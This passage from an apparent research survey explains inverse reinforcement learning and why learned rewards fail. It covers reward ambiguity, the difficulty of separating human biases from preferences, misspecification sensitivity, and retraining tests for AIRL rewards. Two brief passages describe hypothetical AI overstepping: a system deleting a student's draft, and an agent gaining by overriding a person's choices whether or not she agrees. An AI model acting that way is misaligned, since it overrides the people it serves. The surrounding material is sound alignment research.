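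Skalse and colleagues proved that a learned reward can be wrong by any amount in a new environment where an action's outcomes have different probabilities. For any number, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly but gives the action an average reward equal to that number in the new environment. For example, suppose the camera catches 20% of speeding drivers on the original road but only 5% on a new one. A reward of −273 for speeding and being fined, and 67 for speeding without a fine, averages −1 on the original road, the same as the driver's fears. On the new road, it averages 50.

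No sensible algorithm would choose those numbers, but then what the agent does on the new road is determined by the algorithm's bias toward sensible numbers rather than by the demonstrations. The theorem also requires the reward to depend on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there are fewer possibilities, and they can be specified exactly.

### One free number for every state

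Cao and colleagues considered a demonstrator who usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one, and does so less often the worse it is. Given how often she takes each action, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here π(a|s) is how often she takes action a in state s, λ measures how random her choices are, and T(s'|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s'. The values v(s) can be any numbers. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. Her behaviour fixes 300 of them, because the four action frequencies in each state must add up to one, and leaves the other 100 free.

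Each free number v(s) is the reward the demonstrator expects from state s onwards, so choosing v means deciding how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads. If v is zero everywhere, all the appeal is in the action, so the driver slows down because she likes slowing down, not because it might prevent a crash. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods implicitly make this kind of assumption and treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

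A perfect demonstrator therefore reveals less than an imperfect one. If the driver always slows, we can infer that slowing is better, but not by how much. If she slows 90% of the time on one road and 60% on another, we can also infer how much more slowing matters on the first. This inference works only if her lapses follow the assumed pattern, and real people's mistakes may not.

The same freedom is what makes the size of Hussenot and colleagues' exploration bonus partly arbitrary. If every logit at history h rises by a constant c(h), the clone acts as before, but the inferred bonus becomes

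$$B'(h,a) = B(h,a) + c(h) - \gamma\, c(h')$$

This is potential shaping with Φ = −c. Suppose the constant is 3 at one history and 0 at all others, with γ = 0.99. The bonus for the step leading to that history falls by 2.97, and the bonus for the next step rises by 3. A plot of the bonus over time would show a dip and then a spike, although the two clones act identically. A low bonus just after an agent drops its key might therefore reflect the lost key, or only arbitrary constants the network learned.

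Comparing totals over whole runs is safer. If two runs begin the same way, the constants cancel from the discounted totals, except for a term for the final history. A plain sum leaves a surplus, 0.03 in this example, and such remainders can add up over a long run.

This algorithm also has a problem of its own, because it assigns avoided actions a fixed low value that does not change with the constants at each history. Two clones that predict the demonstrator equally well could therefore produce bonuses that train agents to behave differently.

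### Watching in more than one environment

The camera example suggests that watching the driver somewhere else would help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough. Suppose two drivers have the same reward function but live in towns with different roads. Applying the formula above to each driver gives two expressions for the reward, each with its own unknown v, and these must agree for every state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, this makes 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the towns differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. Two different discount factors can also be enough, even with the same roads, because shaping that cancels at one discount factor doesn't cancel at another.

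*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two settings differ enough to recover the reward. The test puts the equations in a matrix. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations in it, is one less than twice the number of states. The researchers tried this on two versions of a 100-square grid in which moves sometimes went astray, with more of this noise in one version than in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward. The condition also held when they kept the noise the same and varied only the discount factor.

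Both results assume that the observer knows how each environment works. Even small errors can change the rank of a matrix, so two towns can seem different enough only because someone estimated their traffic badly.

An observer who can design the environments can do better. Amin and Singh ignore differences in units, such as counting rewards in dollars or cents. They find the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, they offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the driver is indifferent between a guaranteed fine and a 10% chance of injury, a fine is a tenth as bad for her as an injury. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

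Nobody can run that experiment with real injuries, and Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. They also tested a weaker experimenter who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. For the simulated agent, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 when the algorithm used earlier results to choose the mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked them at random. The choice of environments matters as well as their number, at least for an agent that plans perfectly.

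Asking the driver whether she would rather have a trip with a fine or a trip with an injury could also help identify her motive, without removing the camera. Skalse and colleagues show that enough comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every step that can occur, provided people's errors follow a known pattern.

### Known rewards and sets of rewards

Prior knowledge of the reward also helps. Suppose the observer knows that speeding saves the driver 1 unit and assumes that she cares about nothing else except injuries and fines. Let I be her loss from an injury and F her loss from a fine. If she slows on the road with a camera, then

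$$0.02\,I + 0.2\,F \ge 1$$

Every pair (I, F) that satisfies this condition could explain her behaviour, and the set of all such pairs is called the feasible reward set. It contains (100, 0), where she fears only injury, and (0, 10), where she fears only a fine. It excludes (0, 0), because someone with neither fear would speed. If she also slows on the road without a camera, then I must be at least 50, so fear of a fine cannot be the whole explanation. She may still fear a fine, because F can be any value from zero upwards.

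Knowing the task reward is enough only if we also assume that just two other things matter to her. A bonus that can take any form could cancel the task reward exactly, leaving a total of zero, which again fits any behaviour. The shorter the list of possible motives, the more we can learn about their weights from behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from finance, a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. Observing any number of such firms would not be enough to recover an unrestricted reward function. Once the researchers specified that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two environments were enough to recover the weights exactly. However, the list has to be right. If it leaves out fines, an algorithm will attribute the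 caution of a driver who fears them to some other motive.

Recent work often keeps the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations instead of committing to one too early. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this to several demonstrators who are all imperfect. For each one, someone has to state in advance an upper limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The method finds the rewards consistent with each demonstrator and keeps those consistent with all of them. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it is certain to shrink the set if she spends enough of her time on actions that nobody had shown before and the limit stated for her is small enough in comparison.

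Kim and colleagues also prove that, with varied enough demonstrators, the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would provide, even if none of them is nearly perfect. This is useful when good demonstrators are scarce, but it helps less with identifying motives, because even a perfect demonstrator's set is ambiguous. It contains constant rewards, under which all behaviour is equally good. If all the demonstrations come from roads with cameras, it also contains both of the driver's fears.

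An agent needs a single reward to train on, and averaging the possible rewards can be worse than guessing one of them. Averaging the driver's two possible fears gives a loss of 50 for an injury and 5 for a fine. An agent with this reward slows down past a camera. Where there is no camera, speeding gains 1 and carries an expected loss from injury of 2% × 50 = 1, so the agent is indifferent between speeding and slowing down. A driver with either one of the fears would not be indifferent.

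### Motives that no experiment separates

Some differences in motive cannot be detected from behaviour, however many environments the demonstrator is observed in. The clearest cases involve things the demonstrator cannot influence, such as the weather. A driver who hates rain and a driver who loves it may take every bend in the same way, because neither can change how much it rains. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

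An agent may still behave correctly without that knowledge. In one of the same paper's experiments, wind blew the agent across a grid. The researchers watched four experts who faced different winds, but the researchers did not recover the true reward, and more experts would not have helped. Even so, a policy trained on the reward they did recover was optimal under a new pattern of wind. The ambiguity would matter if a new agent had a choice the experts lacked. For example, a delivery robot that can pick a dry route needs to know whether rain is bad in itself.

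Other motives can't be separated because the outcomes they concern always occur together. A serious crash hurts the driver, frightens her children and costs her money. If these outcomes occur together in every environment that anyone can find or build, then every way of dividing the total loss among them predicts the same driving. Motives can also be inseparable because the state description omits what distinguishes them. If it records only that she was injured, even a perfectly identified reward will not show whether she minds for her own sake or for her children's.

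Habit is even harder to identify, because a driver who slows in the rain out of habit will do so even on a closed track where nobody can get hurt. The identifiability theorems assume that her choices reflect what she wants, so an algorithm that relies on them would infer that she enjoys driving slowly in the rain.

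## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

People put things off, misjudge probabilities and give in to temptation. An algorithm that assumes that choices are rational will treat these systematic mistakes, like the driver's habit of slowing, as signs of what people want.

Suppose a student has nine days to write a paper. The finished paper is worth 30 points to her, minus 10 for the day of effort it takes and 1 for each day she puts it off. Writing it on the first day would earn her 20 points, but she writes it on the ninth and gets only 12. An algorithm that knows these numbers and assumes she is rational will conclude that she values delay at more than 1 point a day.

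A better explanation is that she gives only half weight to anything that isn't happening today. On the first day, writing the paper at once seems worth 30/2 − 10 = 5 points, while writing it tomorrow seems worth 29/2 − 10/2 = 9.5. She therefore puts it off, and does the same every day until the ninth, when the only alternative is not to write it at all. This is a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a common model of procrastination.

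Both explanations predict the same nine days, but an assistant that acted on the first would help her put the paper off. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a month early, expecting to need two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system that acted on this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

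### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner turns a person's reward function into a policy, and it includes all of their foresight, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy.

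They single out three pairs that fit any behaviour perfectly and explain nothing about it. Applied to the student, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else | She wanted each thing she did for its own sake |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wanted nothing |
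| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else | She disliked each thing she did and did it anyway |

The zero reward and the reward for whatever the demonstrator did fit her behavior even if we assume she is perfectly rational. Reversal becomes possible only when we drop that assumption. Every pair (p, R) then has an opposite, (−p, −R), that fits the same behavior. In the opposite pair, the person wants the reverse and is as bad at getting it as she was good at getting what she wanted in the original. For example, a chess champion who is trying to win makes the same moves as a player who is trying to lose and is extremely bad at it.

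This matters for an agent that is supposed to serve the person. Its regret under a reward function is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best possible return. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues:

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever policy the agent adopts, its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward, for some reward function that observation alone cannot rule out. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including bizarre ones, so it doesn't show that a sensible guess about the student would usually turn out badly.

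More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, which is what she would do in every situation. Suppose someone offers the student the chance, a week before the nine days begin, to commit to a starting date. She will choose the last day if she values delay, but the first if she discounts the future, because from that distance she gives every day the same half weight. Her choice would distinguish these two explanations, but it wouldn't rule out the greedy planner, whose reward function can include 1 point for whichever date she picks. A perfectly rational person would reveal more about her reward function in each new environment, but someone whose planner is unknown might not.

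### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any pair that fits into the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few more instructions, so all three are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

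The argument holds only in a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but they would need to know the answer first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the right pair is much more complex than the empty ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to include its strength for each good. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when an experimenter argues with them. A correct separation of wants from mistakes would therefore contain information that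 isn't in the behaviour. This is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, since the reversed pair is a serious enough problem.

### How much has to be assumed

An algorithm therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot get these from observation alone, so it needs some model of the person to learn their motives, but this leaves open how detailed the model must be.

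The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that the result matters much in practice. When Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agrees in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, but describes sometimes trying and failing to lose at chess to his young daughter. Context, such as the $700,000 prize in Kasparov's match, distinguishes the two cases, and an algorithm has to know that this prize is worth more than 700,000 Monopoly dollars.

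Russell's example does suggest that a weak assumption can rule out a lot. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to reject the reversed pair for Kasparov. It isn't enough to decide between the two explanations of the student's behavior, because she finishes her paper under both.

People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong attributes this to an evolved capacity for modelling other minds that is similar from person to person. As evidence that this capacity is specific to humans and not pure logic, Armstrong points out that people also mistakenly attribute motives to the weather and the stock market. On this view, aliens could have the same information about us and still misread what we want.

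A commenter on the essay replied that no special capacity is needed. A new factory worker can learn what it means for a machine to be "flooping" by hearing a colleague use the word several times, and aliens could learn what "wants to take a walk" means from labelled examples. Armstrong objected that goals, unlike doorknobs, are interpretations we put on agents. This disagreement matters less than it seems to for someone building a system, because the people who label the examples provide the normative assumptions. Labels will work well for clear cases, but labellers may disagree about a student who insists she works best under pressure.

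Another possibility is to look at how a decision was made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to please him by losing and infer from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are opposite in this hand. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But someone would still have to work out what the variables in the code represent, and doing the same for a brain is much harder.

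Getting this wrong affects how an agent acts as well as what it predicts. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that maximises an irrational person's inferred reward can gain by overriding her choices. A system that was sure the student's delays were mistakes would have an incentive to prevent them whether or not she agreed.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn how a person plans, instead of having a designer specify it. They simulated twelve demonstrators in 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes didn't go as intended. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Five had a bias, such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting. The other six were versions of these that also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate the planning, and the algorithm then searched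 for rewards that made the network reproduce each demonstrator's behaviour.

The researchers assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way in every grid. That assumption alone does not rule out mistaking a perfect planner for one that pursues the opposite of its reward, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the algorithm the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In the other, they gave it none, but first trained its network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to the data. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal agent would earn by following it.

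| What the algorithm assumed | Share of the maximum reward, average of all demonstrators | Correct predictions of the perfect planner's moves in altered grids |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards in some grids | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| A nearly perfect planner, then adjusted | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| A planner with random errors only | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| A perfect planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Only that planning is the same everywhere | 2.6% | 72.4% |

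Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. With only the assumption that planning is consistent, the algorithm made the best predictions but inferred an almost worthless reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has found the right motive.

In a long project, the model that best predicts a person's actions can be wrong about what they want. Suppose a pianist practises scales for 99 days to prepare for an audition on the hundredth. A model in which she loves scales predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the audition but wrongly predicts rest on two of the practice days scores 98, so an algorithm that selects for accuracy will choose the first model. If the orchestra then hires her without an audition, that model will predict that she keeps practising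 just as much.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their method. Neural networks only approximate planning, and the approximation lowered the reward more than learning the biases raised it. For the demonstrator that planned perfectly, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the two learned versions. The exact model also scored at least 87.5% with every biased demonstrator that made no random errors. But it assumed that demonstrators never make such errors, and its score fell to 8.7% for one whose only fault was making them. All twelve demonstrators were programs, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

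### How far a small error can move the reward

Most researchers still specify the planner themselves. According to Rawat and Rust, both economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward. Economists explain apparently random choices by supposing that the person knows something the observer doesn't. Some apparent mistakes are therefore sensible decisions. But no model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error in the model does.

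Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some models of human choice are more robust to error than others. If an algorithm assumes perfect choices, any departure from that assumption can lead it to learn the wrong reward. Under the common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, people choose better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on the actions' values. An algorithm that assumes this will still learn a reward whose best policy is correct as long as the person's most frequent choice in each situation is the best one, even if her errors don't follow the assumed formula. The student doesn't meet this condition, because her most frequent choice is to wait.

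None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the resulting error can be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the learned reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

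For example, suppose the driver gains 900 points for driving onto the bridge and loses 1,000 one step later. These cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, so an algorithm that assumes 0.9 can't determine whether they are part of her reward. If the correct factor is 0.89, an agent that plans with it gains 10 points by crossing. If both numbers were a hundred times larger, they would still cancel at 0.9, but the agent would gain 1,000. Even a tiny error in the discount factor can therefore make the bridge outweigh everything else in the agent's reward.

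Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found a bad worst case, in which actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, and a model that is almost exactly right about a person still leads to a very wrong reward. But to construct this case they had to alter the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

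They then proved that the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, provided that behaviour responds regularly to rewards. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads her to choose vanilla. The guarantee can be weak in practice. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, their formula guarantees only that the error in the human model is at most about 7.3. With an error that large, the model could give a person's usual action less than a 0.1% chance.

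Their experimental results were better than the formula requires. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Many didn't allow properly for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. An algorithm based on the assumption that they played near-perfectly gave a wrong estimate of where they were trying to land. As the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the model, the estimate steadily improved.

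Skalse and Abate criticise the theory behind these results. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true. They also measure error by the numerical distance between rewards, although numerically close rewards can rank policies in opposite orders. The experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so nothing like the bridge could arise. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. A small error in the human model is therefore much less dangerous when there is a short and correct list of possible motives than when any reward function is allowed.

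Mistakes can even help reveal what a person wants, if the observer models them correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so her choice doesn't show which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows she is optimistic learns which reward she prefers, while one who assumes she is rational may conclude that she doesn't mind falling.

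### Assumptions from language models

Armstrong later suggested that language models could supply normative assumptions, because the text they learn from is full of people explaining one another's behaviour. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov had made a poor move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. This was an easy test, because Armstrong had mentioned in the second prompt that Kasparov was trying to encourage her to play.

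One commenter got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but varied and unhelpful ones from the original version. The assumptions may therefore depend partly on whose feedback a company used. Armstrong adds that even if a model handles the word "flourishing" well in text, it may not apply the word to the world as people would.

Amin, Dennler and Bobu, in *GIFT*, use a language model in this way to help robots apply a learned reward to new objects. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. An ordinary learned reward may favour only paintbrushes. GIFT gives GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, descriptions of what the person did alongside other movements she did not prefer, and asks what intention explains the difference. The answer might be "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets modelling clay, GPT-4o uses this intention to decide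 that the clay should count as a paintbrush, and that a toothbrush should not. The reward function stays the same:

$$\tilde R(\xi') = R\big(f(\xi')\big)$$

Here ξ′ is a sequence of states with new objects, and f replaces each relevant object with its counterpart from training.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, and measured how often the adapted reward picked whichever of two movements the person would prefer. The comparison methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without giving it an intention. GIFT beat the best of these by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on the simpler tasks of carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill. Without an intention, GPT-4o often missed objects that mattered. On a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and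 storing an iPhone, as intended.

The inferred intention is a guess about what the person wants. "Pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" both fit a demonstration with a paintbrush, but only the first includes clay. Amin and colleagues note that the language model may infer an intention that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT cannot abstain when the intention is uncertain. An intention is also not always a motive. Someone who keeps coffee away from a laptop may be worried about the laptop or about her employer's reaction, and "avoid liquids near electronics" fits both.

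GIFT's simulated tests didn't require it to recognise mistakes, because the preferred movements were generated from a known reward. For the student who starts every paper on the last day, a language model would have to infer whether she intended to finish the paper or to work under pressure. It would probably infer the first, as most people would, because so much has been written about procrastination.

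## Whether a learned reward can train a new agent

Whatever an algorithm assumes about the demonstrator, it produces one reward function, and someone then trains a new agent on it. A reward function can fit the demonstrations well and still be useless for training a new agent, partly because of how most current algorithms learn rewards.

### A policy against a classifier

Early IRL algorithms trained a policy to completion every time they adjusted the reward. This is too slow when the policy is a large neural network, so most current methods adjust the reward and the policy in turn, a little at a time. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, adversarial IRL (AIRL). It trains a policy to behave like the demonstrator and a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the two apart.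 Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains on these records and the demonstrations, and gets better at telling which is which.
3. The algorithm converts the discriminator's output into a reward, which is high for actions that look like the demonstrator's.
4. The policy trains on this reward for a while before the next round.

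The discriminator has a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrator, π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy would take it, and f is a neural network that the algorithm trains. The policy's reward is

$$r(s,a) = \log D(s,a) - \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

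Suppose the wet-road driver brakes before 80% of bends, the policy brakes before only 20%, and f has already settled at the logarithm of the driver's frequencies. For braking, D is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and the reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The reward for not braking is about −1.39, so the policy learns to brake more often. Once the policy matches the driver by braking before 80% of bends, the discriminator can't tell them apart, so D is 0.5 for both actions and the reward is zero.

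The reward that trained the policy to brake is now gone, leaving only f, which is −0.22 for braking and −1.61 for not braking. These numbers only reflect how often the driver brakes. In Cao and colleagues' formula, this is the case where v is zero everywhere and all of an action's appeal comes from the action itself. Fu and colleagues found that such rewards often just encouraged an agent to mimic the demonstrator, even after the researchers had changed the environment so that mimicry no longer worked.

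An older method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), gives a new agent even less to learn from. Its discriminator has no separate f, and at the end of successful training it outputs 0.5 for everything. Yet GAIL can imitate as well as AIRL. On a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, compared with 1,538 for the demonstrator. A method's imitation score is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned a usable reward.

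Fu and colleagues' remedy was to split f into two networks:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the part of f that reflects where an action leads. The remaining term, g, depends only on the current state and serves as the reward. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and meets a mild condition, then g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

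Researchers tested whether a learned reward could train a new agent by changing the environment after learning the reward. In one task, an agent had learned to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to go right. Only agents trained on the state-only reward, which depends on the agent's state and not its actions, reached the goal consistently. In another task, they shrank and disabled two of a simulated ant's legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. It scored 130, far below the 316 scored by an agent trained on the true reward, while the policy that GAIL had copied from demonstrations scored −59.

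Restricting the reward to the state also has a drawback. Such a reward cannot penalise harsh braking itself unless the state records how hard the driver is braking. When Fu and colleagues used AIRL purely for imitation on another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

### The retraining test

To test directly whether a learned reward can pass on a behaviour, researchers can freeze the reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and see what the agent does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that researchers should use this retraining test much more often. Most studies had reported only how well the original agent behaved, and that agent had trained alongside the reward. They say that if a reward cannot train another agent, the method has learned a policy rather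 than a reward.

The original agent can do well with a reward that fails this test because it trained on a long series of rewards, of which this was only the last. Suppose the agent begins by speeding through every bend. The discriminator uses speed to tell the agent from the driver, so the reward penalises speeding. Once the agent has learned to slow down, speed no longer distinguishes the two, and the discriminator may come to rely on small differences in steering. The final reward may then depend mostly on steering. A new agent that speeds will visit states that the discriminator has not been trained on for a long time, and the reward there may have drifted to almost any value.

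*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a learned reward in a new environment, errors come both from the reward and from imperfect knowledge of how the new environment works. For example, an agent driving a lorry may skid because it doesn't know how the lorry moves on ice, even if its learned reward is good.

### Common-sense reward

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) applied the retraining test to something that resembles a motive more than a task does. They divided the reward into a task reward, which covers what to accomplish, such as mopping the floor, and a common-sense reward, which covers how to behave during any task. A household robot, for example, should move safely, handle delicate objects with care, save electricity and close the cupboard doors. They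 assumed that engineers can write the task reward, and tried to learn only the common-sense reward from demonstrations.

They used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Since Meta-World has no common-sense rewards, they invented two. One rewarded moving the gripper at a speed close to 0.8, and the other rewarded actions whose total size was close to 3. They trained expert agents on the task reward plus one of these, recorded the experts, and ran a version of AIRL in which the task reward was known.

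The first experiment used 60,000 demonstrations of a single task, reaching for a point past a wall. The agent that trained alongside the reward learned the right speed, but a new agent trained on the finished reward did not, even though the task and target point were the same. The correlation between the learned and the true common-sense reward was only 0.18. The new agent still completed the task every time, so measuring only task success would not have revealed the problem.

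The next two experiments varied the demonstrations. In the second, each reward came from five experts who did the same task with different targets, such as a drawer in five places. In the third, the demonstrations covered six tasks with five targets each. Every task had its own policy, but all the discriminators shared one network for the common-sense reward.

| Demonstrations | The new agent's task | Speed, as a share of the target | Action size, as a share of the target |
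|---|---|---|---|
| One task, five targets | Same task, new targets | 82–93% | 90–92% |
| One task, five targets | A different task | 20–50% | 43–63% |
| Six tasks, five targets each | An unseen task | 86% | 92% |
| None (task reward only) | The same unseen task | 40% | 52% |

When the reward was learned from several tasks, its correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed. On an unseen task, the new agent's speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert trained on the true reward and 0.32 for an agent with the task reward alone. The learned reward closed about three-quarters of the gap between those two agents, and the new agent still completed the task 98.9% of the time. By contrast, rewards learned from one task seem to have added almost nothing on other tasks, where agents did about as well as one with no common-sense reward. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

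The variety of targets mattered more than the number of demonstrations. The five-target experiments used 50,000 demonstrations, fewer than the 60,000 that had failed with a single target. Glazer and colleagues argue that a network that must separate experts from learners in many tasks cannot rely on the peculiarities of any one task. Knowing the task reward also helped. When they used AIRL to learn the whole reward for each task, the agent moved at only 0.11 and completed the task 67.5% of the time, even though this method also had demonstrations of the test task.

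The experts in these experiments were trained agents, and their "common sense" was a single target number. A preferred speed of 0.8 is hardly a motive, but that makes the negative result more informative, because a method that fails to preserve a target speed is unlikely to preserve a concern for delicate objects. The positive result is encouraging for motives that show up in many activities, but learning from varied activities removes only the peculiarities that differ between them. If the driver commutes, shops and collects her children on roads that all have speed cameras, demonstrations from all three errands still fit both of her fears.

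Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool demonstrations from agents that have different rewards but act in the same environment. They assume that a few common components make up all the rewards, so one agent's data can fill in for places that another never visited. The rewards they learned transferred to new environments with less regret than those from the comparison methods.

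In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm chooses the conditions under which the expert demonstrates, such as a heavier object or a more slippery surface. It first tries every available setting in turn, then repeatedly picks the one likely to reduce its remaining uncertainty most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Its guarantees hold only if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

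### A retraining test with human demonstrators

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, ran the test on rewards learned from the tracks of 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, where navigators have to judge the sea ice. A new agent trained on a frozen AIRL reward reached its destination in 59.1% of trials, compared with 8.9% for random movement. In a variant that also inferred a hidden description of each vessel, the new agent reached its destination in 59.2% of trials, but the policy trained alongside the reward reached it in only 4.2%. The reward in this variant was much better than the policy trained with it, the reverse of what Glazer and colleagues found with a single task.

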